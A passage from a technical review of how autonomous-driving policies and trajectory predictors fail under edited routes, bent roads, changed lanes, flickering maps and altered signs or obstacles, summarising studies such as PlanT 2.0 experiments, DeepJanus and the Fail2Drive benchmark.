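| TransFuser++ | 4.94 | 2.12 | 68.5% | 50.2% |

The drop for PlanT 2.0 is large compared with the variation between training seeds, which had a standard deviation of 2.9 for both versions. The planner still covered most of each route, so its score fell mainly because it committed more infractions.

The drop could have occurred because PlanT 2.0 had memorised Town13 or because the second version's training data was less varied, and Gerstenecker and colleagues mention both explanations. Town13 made up almost 40% of the original version's roughly 500,000 training examples. To keep the total the same without Town13, they repeated examples from the other towns, so each was used about 1.7 times on average. A third version, trained with Town13 but without an equally large and varied set of examples from other towns, would help separate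 the two explanations. If it scored close to 28.6 in Town13, experience of the town itself would be the better explanation.

PlanT 2.0 cannot have memorised buildings, because its input doesn't include them. It receives a list of nearby road users and obstacles, the route, the speed limit and a simple map of the lanes within a 64 m square. It could still recognise a road layout or a typical arrangement of vehicles. Town13 may also contain situations that are rare elsewhere, in which case the drop reflects too little training on those situations rather than a misleading cue.

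In addition to the usual training, *Dreaming Across Towns* discouraged its network from using features that reveal which training town an image comes from. Its success rate rose in both of the towns left out of training. It also trained the network to predict the content of future camera views, so the gain is only partial evidence that location shortcuts had hurt performance.

A policy trained in one town can still drive well in others. *CORAL* (2026) trained a lidar-based policy by reinforcement learning in Town05 alone. The policy succeeded in 99% of drives there, at least 93% in four other towns, and 68% in the worst of the eight towns tested. These percentages aren't comparable with those of PlanT 2.0, because the tasks and scoring differ.

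### Turning the car and moving it closer

A policy can also rely on the car's position within a scene. Gerstenecker and colleagues tested this in open loop, using four scenarios in which an obstacle blocked the lane and oncoming traffic made it unsafe to pull out. With the car parallel to the lane, PlanT 2.0 planned to wait. When they rotated the car by about 10 to 15 degrees, its planned speed jumped to that of normal driving, which would have taken the car into the oncoming traffic.

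The cause appears to be the expert's consistency. PDM-Lite starts to steer around an obstacle only when the road is clear, and the training data contain only successful drives, so in the recordings a car at an angle beside an obstacle can always continue safely. The clear road causes the car both to turn and to keep driving, just as the hazard causes both the light and the braking in the dashboard example. The random shifts and rotations in PlanT 2.0's training reduced the policy's reliance on the car's angle as a shortcut but did not remove it. A route variant could trigger this shortcut if the car arrives at an obstacle at an unusual angle, such as just after another manoeuvre.

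In another scenario, a parked vehicle pulls out in front of the car. As Gerstenecker and colleagues moved the car closer, PlanT 2.0 at first planned to drive more slowly, as it should. At less than 6 m, it planned to drive at 36 km/h, straight into the other vehicle. They explain the collisions they saw in closed loop as follows:

1. CARLA uses a distinctive arrangement of parked cars for this scenario, and PlanT 2.0 plans two seconds ahead. It learns to brake when it recognises the arrangement, before anything has moved.
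2. CARLA decides when the parked vehicle pulls out based on the speed of the ego vehicle. If PlanT 2.0 brakes too early, the vehicle pulls out later than usual.
3. The car is now close to a vehicle that is still parked, which never happened in the expert's drives.
4. PlanT 2.0 accelerates, and the vehicle pulls out in front of it.

Compounding error and a shortcut combine here. An early reaction that looks cautious takes the car into a situation with no training examples. If a tester moves this scenario but copies the parked cars along with it, the policy could still use the shortcut. Changing the arrangement of the parked cars would show whether the policy brakes for the vehicle or for that arrangement.

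PlanT 2.0's planned path also goes wrong because it copies PDM-Lite, which changes lanes along almost the same curve every time. When Gerstenecker and colleagues moved the car closer to an obstacle, PlanT 2.0 recognised the need to move over but did not plan a sharper turn, so its path ran into the obstacle. This is separate from its habit of reacting to cones, which is a failure to recognise what blocks the lane.

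Moving a route to a faster road can also change the decision. PlanT 2.0 does not receive the car's current speed, because including it led to causal confusion and worse driving in early tests. Gerstenecker and colleagues infer that the model uses the speed limit as a substitute. When they raised the limit from 50 to 100 and 120 km/h in a scene with a crossing pedestrian, the planned stopping point moved closer to the pedestrian. A slow-moving car might then brake too little, or even accelerate, to match the braking pattern the model learned for fast roads.

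Some location effects arise simply because the policy receives no information about a nearby obstacle. On certain rural roads, oncoming vehicles cut into the car's lane while a fence on the right limits the room to move aside. PDM-Lite takes the fence into account, but PlanT 2.0 receives no information about fences and repeatedly hits them. Moving aside in the same way would be safe on a road without a fence.

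Gerstenecker and colleagues found these faults by editing the input, then looked for explanations in the training data and the expert's rules. They did not retrain PlanT 2.0 with a different expert to confirm the causes. Zimmerlin and colleagues came closest to such a test when they changed PDM-Lite's braking, and the networks that learned from it then hit far fewer pedestrians. Researchers could test the rotation shortcut in a similar way by adding training recordings in which the expert starts to pull out, sees an oncoming car and moves back. If the jump in speed at 10 to 15 degrees then disappeared, that would support the explanation.

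## What happens when the road's shape or lane count changes?

A town left out of training differs from the training towns in its buildings, traffic and road shapes, so a lower score there doesn't show which difference caused it. *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere* (Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues, 2021) isolated the road's shape by taking recordings of real traffic and bending the map just ahead of a vehicle, leaving the road behind it unchanged.

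The models tested were trajectory predictors, the networks in a modular stack that forecast where other vehicles will drive. Each predictor receives two seconds of a vehicle's motion, its neighbours' motion and a lane map, and forecasts the vehicle's motion over the next three seconds. The tests are open-loop and cover only this module. The recordings come from Argoverse, a dataset covering 290 km of lanes in Pittsburgh and Miami.

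### Bending a mapped road

The map is a list of points along the lanes. Bahari and colleagues first shift and rotate it so that the vehicle sits at the origin and faces along the x-axis. They then move each point (s_x, s_y) sideways:

s̃ = (s_x, s_y + f(s_x − b)).

The function f is zero for negative values and b is 5 m, so the bend starts 5 m ahead of the vehicle. They use three shapes for f:

- A *smooth turn* follows f(x) = α₂x^α₃ for a length α₁, then continues straight in the direction it has reached.
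- A *double turn* subtracts a copy of the smooth turn that starts β₂ metres later. The road swings out, then runs parallel to its old course.
- A *ripple* follows f(x) = γ₁(1 − cos(2πγ₂x)), so the road swings out and back repeatedly.

In the illustration of the smooth turn, α is (10, 0.002, 3). Ten metres into the bend, the road has moved sideways by 0.002 × 10³ = 2 m and points about 31 degrees away from its original direction. A double turn with the same values and a gap of 10 m ends parallel to the original road and 6 m to the side of it.

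The recorded vehicle may have been driving too fast for the new bend. On a curve of radius R, the highest possible speed is

v_max = √(μgR),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and μ is the friction coefficient, which they set to 0.7. They take the tightest radius on the new road and slow down the recorded approach if it exceeds this limit. Their example of a ripple, with γ₁ = 6 and γ₂ = 0.017, has a tightest radius of about 14.6 m. The limit is therefore √(0.7 × 9.81 × 14.6), or about 10 m/s (36 km/h).

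The limit makes a bend drivable, but the bend may still be unnatural. The ripple's curvature jumps from zero to its maximum at the 5 m mark, whereas the curvature of real roads usually increases gradually.

### How often the forecasts left the road

For each scene and predictor, Bahari and colleagues tried 60 bends and kept the one that put the most forecast points off the road. The table gives the share of scenes in which at least one forecast point was off the road:

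| Predictor | Original road | Smooth turn | Double turn | Ripple | Worst of all shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneGCN | 1% | 40% | 60% | 62% | 66% |
| WIMP | 1% | 46% | 50% | 58% | 63% |
| DATF | 2% | 77% | 76% | 80% | 82% |
| Rule-based controller | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 66% for LaneGCN is the share of scenes in which the search found at least one harmful bend, not the share of all bends on which LaneGCN fails. A bend counts as harmful if even one forecast point falls off the road. In the worst scenes, 23% of all forecast points were off the road.

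The rule-based controller follows the centre of the lane within the limits of a car's steering. Its 0% result confirms that a vehicle could follow the new roads, but doesn't make the controller a good predictor in general, because real drivers also change lanes.

The bends that sent LaneGCN's forecasts off the road also sent DATF's off in 82% of cases and WIMP's in 61%, with no new search for either model. The three networks therefore share much of the weakness. All three did worse on sharper bends, and their forecasts left the road more often on left turns than right turns, perhaps because of an imbalance in the training data.

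### Do the predictors use the map?

Bahari and colleagues suspect that networks forecast a vehicle's path mainly from its past motion and make little use of the map. This can be accurate in most recordings, because a vehicle in a curve has already started to turn, so its last two seconds of motion predict its next three well. Bending the road just ahead of the vehicle makes its past motion misleading.

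*Stay on Track* (Hallgarten, Kisa and colleagues, 2023) compared LaneGCN with a simple rule that extends the vehicle's current motion without using a map. It measured the total probability each predictor gave to forecasts that leave the road. On double turns, this was 57.6% for the rule and 63.9% for LaneGCN, so the map gave LaneGCN no advantage. The map did help on smooth turns, where the figure was 58.2% for the rule and 38.2% for LaneGCN.

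LaneGCN still did badly on double turns when Hallgarten and colleagues trained it without past motion. Its off-road probability was 68.6% there, compared with 1.0% on ordinary roads. Hiding past motion in half of the training examples also made little difference (59.6%), so past motion does not seem to be the whole problem. The networks may have seen too few roads that bend sharply after a straight approach.

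A change of coordinates was far more effective. Hallgarten and colleagues replaced each position's x and y values with its distance along a lane's centreline and its offset to the side. In these *Frenet coordinates* a curved lane becomes a straight line, which removes most of the bend from the network's input. The off-road probability on double turns fell to 3.5% for LaneGCN, and from 67.1% to 3.7% for another predictor, Multipath++. However, accuracy fell slightly on ordinary roads, where the error at the end of LaneGCN's best forecast rose from 1.08 to 1.23 m.

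The weakness also appears in a later predictor, HPTR. Abouelazm, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Boundary-Guided Trajectory Prediction for Road Aware and Physically Feasible Autonomous Driving*, applied the same three shapes to 100 scenes from the newer Argoverse 2 dataset, at 18 strengths each. HPTR's off-road rate rose from 1.5% to 66%. They then restricted its output to paths between the left and right edges of the lanes open to the vehicle. The rate on bent roads fell to 1%, and most of the remaining errors came from smoothing those edges.

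A softer remedy is to penalise off-road forecasts during training. *A Multi-Loss Strategy for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction* (2024) tested this with the Wayformer predictor. On Argoverse 2, bending the roads raised its off-road score from 0.68 to 4.16 without the penalty and from 0.28 to 1.69 with it. The penalty lowered the score on both the original and bent roads, but bends still made it about six times as high. The bent-road scores average results over bends of different types and strengths, so they aren't comparable with the worst-case 66%.

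A network that barely moves the car can also have a misleadingly low off-road rate. In *Path Diffuser*, Lee, Karthikeyan and colleagues (2025) bent the maps given to their network, which generates background traffic for simulations and receives candidate paths that follow the lanes. On average, its vehicles finished 1.37 m from the lane's centre on the original maps and 1.52 m on the bent ones. For a simpler baseline, the distance rose from 1.63 m to 2.48 m. Yet the baseline had the lower off-road rate on the bent maps, 4.98% against 5.40%, probably because most of its vehicles hardly left their starting positions.

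The most effective remedies force the forecast to follow the lanes on the map. They protect against errors on unfamiliar bends, but an incorrect map would make the forecast wrong.

### Similar streets and extra training

To check that their bends were realistic, Bahari and colleagues looked for real streets that resembled them. They took 20,000 map squares, each 200 m across, from each of New York, Paris, Hong Kong and New Mexico. They used LaneGCN's map-reading layers to turn every square into 128 numbers, then retrieved the ten squares whose numbers were closest to those of each bent scene. LaneGCN's forecasts left the road on some of these real streets too.

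The examples show that such failures can happen on real roads, but not how common they are in any city. Because the search used LaneGCN's layers to measure similarity, it may also have favoured streets that LaneGCN fails to distinguish from the bent scenes.

Bahari and colleagues then trained LaneGCN for ten more rounds on a mixture of original and bent scenes:

| Strength of the bend | Scenes with an off-road forecast, before | After |
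|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 7% |
| 3 | 35% | 21% |
| 5 | 49% | 30% |
| 7 | 58% | 38% |
| 9 | 66% | 46% |

At full strength, the share of scenes with an off-road forecast fell by 30%, and the share of off-road points fell by 40%, from 23% to 14%. Accuracy on the original roads stayed the same. The test used the same three shapes as the extra training, so the gain may be smaller on other kinds of bend.

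A car that relies on these predictors would not necessarily crash as often as the figures suggest. In closed loop, a predictor makes a new forecast several times a second. Once the vehicle ahead begins to turn, the predictor can use that motion to correct its next forecast. By then, however, a planner may already have braked or swerved in response to the earlier forecast. Abouelazm and colleagues leave tests with a planner to future work.

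### Pairs of roads on either side of a failure

Most closed-loop tests of road shape concern lane keeping, where the car only has to stay in its lane on an empty road. In *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing*, Riccio and Tonella (2020) searched for *boundary pairs*, which are two similar roads where the car completes one but fails on the other. Each pair shows how much the road has to change to alter the outcome.

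The tool DeepJanus represents a road by ten control points and draws a smooth curve through them. The points are 25 m apart on the initial roads. Every road is flat, has two lanes of fixed width and runs through green grass on a clear day. Each road must fit inside a square and may not cross itself.

The search works as follows:

1. Generate roads that the car can drive without leaving its lane.
2. Copy each road and move one control point in the copy, which gives a pair of similar roads.
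3. Drive both roads in BeamNG, a simulator with detailed vehicle physics, and score the pair.
4. Keep the best pairs, move a control point in one road of each, and repeat for 100 generations.
5. Store the pairs in which one road passes and the other fails.

Two scores guide the search, one of which measures how close the pair is to the boundary. For each road, DeepJanus takes half the lane's width and subtracts the car's largest distance from the lane's centre. It then multiplies the two results, and lower products are better. Suppose the lane is 4 m wide and the car strays by up to 1.2 m on one road and 1.9 m on the other. The results are 0.8 and 0.1, so the product is 0.08. If a further change makes the car stray by 2.1 m on the second road, that road's result becomes −0.1. The product is now negative, so the pair lies across the boundary and gets the best possible score of −1.

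The other score, which rewards variety, is the distance from the pair to the nearest stored pair, minus a small multiple of the distance between the pair's own two roads. DeepJanus uses a weighted *Levenshtein distance*, the smallest total weight of edits needed to turn one sequence into another. Each sequence lists the points and angles along a road's centreline, so the order of the curves matters. If a new pair is too close to a stored one, DeepJanus keeps the pair whose roads are more similar.

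Riccio and Tonella tested two versions of a network that steers from a single camera: a weaker one trained on one wavy road and a stronger one trained on 30 varied roads. They judged whether a failure mattered using American road-design guidelines, which recommend a curve radius of at least 47 feet (14.3 m) at the test speed of 15 mph.

Only one of the 142 roads that the stronger network failed on met the guideline, by a margin of 11 cm, compared with 56 of the 229 that the weaker network failed on. The weaker network therefore failed on many bends it should have been able to drive, while the stronger one failed almost only on bends too tight for a normal road. In 79 of 100 comparisons between failed roads from the two networks, both crowdworkers thought the weaker network's road was easier to drive.

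These counts come from a search for failures, so they aren't failure rates for ordinary roads. Boundary pairs are also especially likely to give different results when a test is repeated, because the car is close to leaving its lane on both roads.

### Generators that look for hard roads

Other tools search only for roads where the car fails. Many of them describe a road by its curvature at successive points, which makes smooth bends easy to produce. In *Diversity-guided Search Exploration for Self-driving Cars Test Generation through Frenet Space Encoding*, Blattner, Kehrer and colleagues (2024) trained a network to predict where BeamNG's built-in driver would leave its lane. Their generator, Frenilla, recombines roads and keeps those with the highest predicted risk, while favouring variety. The car failed on 64% of the roads they ran in the simulator.

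That success may come partly from repeating training examples. On average, the distance between one of Frenilla's roads and its nearest training example was below the limit Frenilla uses to reject duplicates. About 300 of the 1,174 roads were clearly new.

The order of the bends can matter as much as their sharpness. Güllü, Shah and Pfahl (2025), in *An LSTM-based Test Selection Method for Self-Driving Cars*, ran the same built-in driver on 10,000 generated roads, and it failed 3,853. The number of turns, their average angle and their radius did not distinguish the roads it failed from those it passed. A sharp curve near the start was often harmless because the car was still moving slowly, while a gentle curve after a long straight could send it off the road.

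Moving a bend further along a route also changes the speed at which the car reaches it. To isolate the effect of the road's shape, a tester has to match the approach speeds as well as the curves.

### Adding, removing and re-marking lanes

Few experiments change only the number of lanes and measure what the car decides. The closest is a brief addition to the study by Bahari and colleagues, which merged lanes on the map. Forecasts left the road in 14% of scenes, far fewer than with bends. But leaving the road is a poor measure of lane errors, because a forecast can end in the wrong lane and still be on the road.

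Other related work doesn't answer this question directly. *Learning Generalizable Multi-Lane Mixed-Autonomy Behaviors in Single Lane Representations of Traffic* (2021) trained policies on a single-lane ring road and transferred them to multi-lane highways. These roads differ in both shape and lane count, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of either. *PlannerForge* (2026) uses a language model to edit test scenarios for motion planners. It can change the number of other vehicles, their routes and driving styles, and the ego vehicle's goal, but none of these edits changes the lanes.

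Researchers who edit lanes usually do so to test maps. *CleanMAP* (2025) deletes a lane line from a stored map, or draws a new one between two existing lines, and checks whether its software corrects the map. *M3TR* (2024) removes parts of a map, such as the ego vehicle's own lane, and has a network restore them from sensor data. It notes that real road changes are rare in public datasets and lack detailed labels, so researchers have to invent them. Neither test measures how a lane error affects driving.

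A policy could also miss a change in the markings. According to *LANet* (2025), most motion predictors represent the road mainly by lane centrelines. Repainting a dashed line as a solid one does not move the centrelines, so a predictor that receives only centrelines would make the same forecast as before, even though drivers are no longer allowed to change lanes there.

A car could face a changed lane layout on an unaltered road if its map is wrong. *MapDreamer* (2026) generates lane maps from aerial images and first estimates the number of lanes. A version without its mechanism for correcting that estimate missed a turning lane. *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) found that attacks on networks that draw maps from sensor data do more damage where the road's two edges have different shapes, as at forks and merges.

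### Lane dividers that come and go

Some cars draw their own map from sensor data several times a second as they drive. A lane divider may appear on the map one moment and be missing the next. *Stability Under Scrutiny* (Shan, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates two dangers of this. In one, the divider ahead vanishes while the car is overtaking, and the car steers towards the kerb. In the other, flickering dividers make a neighbouring car's ordinary lane change look like the start of a collision.

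They measured this instability in 42 mapping networks and variants. For each element of the map, such as a divider, they compare two nearby moments and calculate

stability = presence × (0.7 × position + 0.3 × shape).

Presence is 1 if the network detects the element at both moments or at neither, and 0.5 if it detects it only once. The position and shape scores are higher the less the drawn line moves and bends between the two moments. A divider detected only once scores at most 0.5, however well the network draws it. A divider missed both times still scores 1 for presence, so readers need to consider accuracy alongside this measure.

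The average presence score also reveals how many elements flicker. A score of 91.2%, for instance, is 8.8 points below the maximum, and each flicker costs half a point per element, so 17.6% of elements flickered. The last column of the table uses this calculation:

| Network | Accuracy | Stability | Elements that flicker |
|---|---|---|---|
| MapTR | 44.1 | 71.6 | 18% |
| MapTR with data from earlier moments | 51.3 | 66.6 | 23% |
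| PivotNet | 57.1 | 84.3 | 0% |
| StreamMapNet | 63.3 | 91.9 | 7% |
| HRMapNet | 67.2 | 75.9 | 15% |
| MapTracker | 76.0 | 90.4 | 13% |

HRMapNet is more accurate than StreamMapNet but much less stable. Giving a network data from earlier moments doesn't always make it more stable. It made this version of MapTR more accurate but less stable, whereas StreamMapNet, which is designed to use such data, improved on both measures.

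Shan and colleagues conclude that accuracy and stability are largely independent, so a developer who chooses a mapping network by accuracy alone may get one whose dividers flicker. They did not connect the networks to a planner, and the two dangerous situations are illustrations, not test results. A planner that stores the last few maps might be unaffected when a divider briefly disappears, but one that uses only the latest map could change its decision, particularly if two plans score almost the same.

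### The missing lane-count experiment

A controlled test could start with a parked van that blocks the right-hand lane of a road with two lanes in the same direction. The tester would build four versions of the road at each site, with the same curves, speed limit, scenery and number of other cars:

| Version | Road to the left of the blocked lane | Right decision |
|---|---|---|
| Base | one free lane in the same direction | move left |
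| Extra lane | two free lanes in the same direction | move left |
| Extra width | one free lane and an equally wide paved strip with no traffic | move left |
| Oncoming lane | one lane with oncoming traffic | wait for a gap, then pass |

The paved strip is necessary because adding a lane also widens the road. If a policy fails to move over in both wide versions, the width is the likely cause. If it fails only with the extra lane, the cause is more likely the lane count or the markings. The oncoming lane tests for the opposite fault, which is pulling out by default when the policy should wait.

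With 30 sites and ten runs of each version, the test needs 1,200 runs per policy. A faster first step would be to edit the lanes in the input of a privileged planner such as PlanT 2.0 and compare the paths it plans.

Testers could use the same sites to study re-marked lines by replacing the van with a slow lorry and comparing a dashed line with a solid one, which the car may not cross to overtake. To measure the effect of flickering maps, they could delete the divider from the planner's input for 0.1, 0.5 or 1 second, just as the car begins to pull out. If the car then steers differently than in reruns with the divider intact, the missing line has changed its decision.

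## What happens when signs and roadside objects change?

Fail2Drive is a controlled closed-loop test of changes to signs and roadside objects, a kind of test that is missing for lane count. Gerstenecker and colleagues built 100 pairs of routes in Town13. Both routes in a pair share a location, road, starting point and traffic settings, and the variant adds one targeted change. The routes average 219 m and overlap little with CARLA's official validation routes in the same town.

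The variants cover 17 new scenario classes in four categories:

- *Robustness* (five classes): the change requires no reaction. Examples are a construction site beside the car's lane, a crowd standing on the sidewalk, and a printed picture of a child or a red light on a bus stop.
- *Visual, longitudinal* (five classes): the car has to brake for something that looks unfamiliar, such as an animal instead of a pedestrian, or a stop sign with part of its face covered.
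- *Visual, lateral* (three classes): the car has to steer around a car parked at an odd angle, a construction site with parts missing or replaced, or an obstacle made of objects that don't normally block the road in CARLA.
- *Behaviour* (four classes): the car has to do something new, such as wait at a completely blocked road or stay behind pedestrians walking in its lane.

The classes are small. *RoG-DAgger* (Zhong, Sicking and colleagues, 2026) lists one policy's success rate for each class. These rates are consistent with ten pairs each for parked cars, custom obstacles and animals, and five for each of the other 14 classes. Weighting the classes by these counts reproduces the policy's overall success rates of 80% on the base routes and 66% on the variants.

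Fail2Drive also includes a toolbox for building more variants. The toolbox adds 17 animals, four large walls (three with photographs of driving scenes and one with bricks) and five altered stop signs to CARLA, and testers can rearrange a scenario's objects without editing its code. Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the word STOP from the road surface in one part of Town13, so testers can check whether a policy stops for the sign or the painted word. They also run a public leaderboard. Developers may not train on the new scenarios or objects but may pretrain on any other data.

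To check that the routes are solvable, the team ran a version of PDM-Lite extended to handle the new scenarios. It succeeded on 97.0% of base routes and 95.3% of variants.

### How much the policies lost

Gerstenecker and colleagues tested seven learned policies with three evaluation seeds. The last column uses the combined score (the harmonic mean of driving score and success rate):

| Policy | Input | Success, base | Success, variants | Relative change in success | Relative change in combined score |
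|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | one camera | 39.1% | 31.4% | −19.7% | −9.1% |
| UniAD | six cameras | 36.3% | 27.6% | −24.0% | −17.6% |
| Orion | six cameras | 52.0% | 46.0% | −11.5% | −7.7% |
| HiP-AD | six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% | −19.8% | −15.1% |
| SimLingo | one camera | 79.3% | 55.0% | −30.6% | −23.1% |
| TransFuser++ | camera and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% | −22.2% | −16.5% |
| PlanT 2.0 | true object positions | 85.0% | 58.0% | −31.8% | −25.0% |
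| Extended PDM-Lite | privileged, rule-based | 97.0% | 95.3% | −1.8% | −1.7% |

The success rate of the learned policies fell by 22.8% on average, or 15 percentage points. PlanT 2.0 lost the most, so accurate object positions alone do not protect a policy from these changes. Its standard version was trained on data that included Town13, but that should help on both routes of a pair. SimLingo, which builds on a model pretrained on large amounts of images and text, lost nearly as much.

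The four strongest learned policies lost very different amounts in the four categories. The table gives the relative change in the combined score, with the number of pairs implied by the class results:

| Category | Pairs | HiP-AD | SimLingo | TransFuser++ | PlanT 2.0 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 25 | +4.1% | −5.9% | −2.2% | −13.7% | −4.4% |
| Visual, longitudinal | 30 | −5.6% | −9.0% | −7.8% | −6.2% | −7.2% |
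| Visual, lateral | 25 | −27.1% | −32.2% | −30.6% | −44.4% | −33.6% |
| Behaviour | 20 | −46.6% | −64.2% | −43.9% | −59.7% | −53.6% |

The weaker policies would distort these averages. UniAD's combined score rose by 84.2% in the lateral category, but only from about 7 to 13.

### New tasks and small edits

The behaviour category has the largest drop, but it is the weakest evidence of sensitivity to small changes. In three of its four classes, the base route contains no scenario, so the car only has to follow the road. The variant adds a task that the policies had not learned. On blocked roads, for instance, the car has to wait 60 seconds until the simulator removes the obstacle, whereas every obstacle in the training data left room to pass.

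In one class, a large wall stands across the road, usually with a picture of a road printed on it. The combined score of each of the four policies fell from around 100 to 0. SimLingo treated the picture as real road and even identified a car in it. TransFuser++ also drove into the wall, although its lidar measures distance and should not be affected by a picture. This class makes up five of the 100 pairs, so it accounts for about five percentage points of the drop in each policy's success rate. Across all 100 pairs, HiP-AD's success rate fell by 14 points and PlanT 2.0's by 27.

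SimLingo also did badly behind pedestrians walking in its lane. It hit them in 87% of runs, and its language output often described a car or cyclist that did not exist. This class and the wall together account for about nine of the 24 points it lost.

These failures would be dangerous on a real road, but they mainly show that the policies have no fallback when lane following stops working. The 22.8% therefore depends heavily on the mix of classes. The same policies would have produced a smaller number on a benchmark with fewer walls and more mailboxes.

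### Taking the construction site apart

The construction site provides better evidence about small edits, because removing a part of it leaves the right decision unchanged. In the earlier PlanT 2.0 study, Gerstenecker and colleagues edited this site in open loop in three ways:

1. They moved it to the opposite lane. PlanT 2.0 still planned a path around it, as if it were in the car's own lane.
2. They moved it to the right, beside the road. PlanT 2.0 again changed its path.
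3. They removed the cones and left the sign in the lane. PlanT 2.0 planned to drive straight on.

They concluded that the cones trigger a fixed manoeuvre wherever they stand, and that the planner ignores the sign. Each edit is illustrated in only one scene, so the results show that the fault exists but not how often it occurs.

Fail2Drive repeated some of these edits in closed loop and included policies with sensors:

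| Edit | Policy | Combined score, base | Combined score, variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cones removed | PlanT 2.0 | 100 | 0 |
| Warning sign removed | TransFuser++ | 33.15 | 0 |
| Warning sign removed | SimLingo | 75.74 | 56.12 |

PlanT 2.0 could have corrected its first plan as it approached the sign, but the closed-loop test showed that it didn't.

Closed-loop testing can also show that a bad plan is harmless. When there was a construction site to the right of its lane, SimLingo slowed down and prepared to move left, but usually continued in its lane. An open-loop test at that moment would have recorded a lane change that rarely happened. PlanT 2.0, however, completed the unnecessary manoeuvre.

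Gerstenecker and colleagues infer that TransFuser++ had learned the pattern that the construction site produces in a lidar scan, because SimLingo has no lidar and its performance fell much less without the sign. This is plausible, but the two networks also differ in design and training. A direct test would delete the sign from only the lidar scan, then from only the camera image. TransFuser++ also did badly at the intact site, so its performance had little room to fall.

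All the edits to construction sites share about five pairs, so each result is based on at most 15 runs of the base route and 15 of the variant. The finding about cones is the best supported because the open-loop and closed-loop results agree.

Which side of the road an object is on can also affect the driving decision. Zhong and colleagues show SimLingo steering left around a construction site into oncoming traffic, although the right side was free. They attribute this to the training data, in which construction sites are mostly on the right, so passing on the left is usually correct.

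### Stop signs

In its stop-sign class, Fail2Drive covers part of the sign with textures such as snow or stickers. SimLingo's stop infractions rose from 6% to 33% of scenarios, mostly with the textures that hid the most of the sign. The network still recognised the signs, but it stopped further from the line. CARLA penalises stopping a few metres early, although this is a much milder fault than driving through the junction.

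With five pairs and three seeds, the increase is probably from one run in 15 to five. Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.17, so the difference could be due to chance.

The other three policies, HiP-AD, TransFuser++ and PlanT 2.0, were unaffected. PlanT 2.0 gets the position of the stopping line from the simulator, so a texture on the sign cannot affect it. Only the HiP-AD and TransFuser++ results are therefore evidence that networks that use sensors can tolerate a partly covered stop sign.

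Many end-to-end networks have no training task that directly concerns signs. Developers mostly train them to detect vehicles, pedestrians and the shape of the road, according to *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The team added the task of locating and classifying traffic lights and signs, which reduced the average error of the planned path on recorded real drives from 0.72 to 0.63 m for a planner called VAD and from 0.34 to 0.29 m for Orion. Both signs and lights contributed to the gain. The extra task also improved closed-loop driving on Bench2Drive, which suggests that the original networks made too little use of signs and lights.

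None of these tests changes what a sign means. A tester could replace a stop sign with a yield sign, or a 50 km/h limit with a 30 km/h limit, and check whether the car obeys the new sign. Fail2Drive has no such class, so its evidence on signs is limited to partly covered stop signs and missing construction warnings.

### Objects that need no reaction

Harmless objects had the smallest effect on the scores, but scores don't always reflect hesitation. PlanT 2.0 and SimLingo drove about 10% slower on these variants, while the other two kept their speed.

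PlanT 2.0 probably swerves wide around a mailbox on the centreline because of its input and training data. The planner receives each object as a class, a bounding box and a speed. According to Gerstenecker and colleagues, the only static objects in its training came from construction sites. The mailbox therefore reaches the planner as a small box, much like a cone, in a place where a cone might stand. The input does not identify it as a mailbox, but the box's position is enough to show that it is not in the way.

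The same input may make PlanT 2.0 look robust to crowds. Its developers left stationary pedestrians out of it because the planner and a pedestrian could otherwise get stuck waiting for each other. If the Fail2Drive tests kept this filter, a crowd standing on the sidewalk could not have affected the planner. Pedestrians who paused in the road would also have disappeared from the input, which may explain some collisions with them.

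Bulat and colleagues tested the effect of the object itself more directly by placing 14 different objects, one at a time, 0.5 m into the lane, with about 8 m of road left free. SimLingo, TransFuser++, HiP-AD and the expert drove past all 14 in each of three runs. TFv6 did not pass the vending machine or the plastic chair in two runs each, but always passed the other 12, which included a trampoline, a playground slide and a traffic cone. In two runs, BridgeDrive passed the vending machine only after the time limit.

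Four refusals in 42 runs are weak evidence, and Bulat and colleagues say more runs are needed. The objects also differ in size and shape, so even a confirmed difference would not show that TFv6 responds to what the object is. The results do show that most of these policies can ignore an unfamiliar object when there is plenty of room.

### Obstacles the policies had not seen

When an unfamiliar object blocks the lane, the policies do much worse. On the custom obstacles, the combined score was 22.8 for TransFuser++ and between 11.4 and 11.9 for HiP-AD, PlanT 2.0 and SimLingo. Many of these obstacles were large and clearly visible to both camera and lidar. Gerstenecker and colleagues show a case in which the obstacle stands out in TransFuser++'s lidar scan, but the network draws no box around it.

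The base route for this class replaces the custom obstacle with a standard parked car or construction site, whichever is closer in size. The two obstacles may therefore differ in shape and width as well as appearance. The base routes were also hard. Across the lateral category, the four policies had combined scores of only about 56 to 68 on them.

Parked cars at odd angles caused a smaller drop. HiP-AD and TransFuser++ often drew the car's bounding box in the direction CARLA normally parks cars, whatever the real angle. TransFuser++ sometimes still got past, because avoiding the car took only a slight change of path. A perception error therefore does not always cause a wrong decision.

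Responses to animals crossing the road show a similar dependence on familiar shapes. HiP-AD and TransFuser++ were more likely to react correctly to deer and zebras, whose long legs look somewhat human, than to pigs and crocodiles. HiP-AD tended to place its pedestrian box around the legs.

A driving model can also fail when it perceives the scene correctly. On a fully blocked road, TransFuser++ detected the vehicle in front of it but planned to continue at full speed. Its combined score in this class fell by 26.7%, the smallest drop of the four.

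PlanT 2.0 and SimLingo had more collisions when an ordinary car, rather than an emergency vehicle, took the ego vehicle's right of way. PlanT 2.0's input has a separate class for emergency vehicles, and its developers had changed the expert so that it always gave way to emergency vehicles in these scenarios, even when it could have crossed first. The planner could therefore learn to yield based on a vehicle's class instead of its approach.

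*AutoAgent0* (2026) offers indirect evidence about where the failures arise. It leaves the driving network unchanged but adds a separate detector and rules that check each planned path for collisions. If no path passes, a language model selects another manoeuvre, such as braking, reversing or steering around the obstacle. This raised the scores of UniAD, BridgeDrive and a third network, SparseDriveV2, and driving scores rose more on the variants than on the base routes. Collisions with pedestrians and animals nearly disappeared, though some of those runs ended with the car stopped and unable to find a way forward. An independent check can therefore catch many of the planners' mistakes, but *AutoAgent0* also trained new detectors for pedestrians and static obstacles, so part of the gain may come from better perception.

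### Templates or free space?

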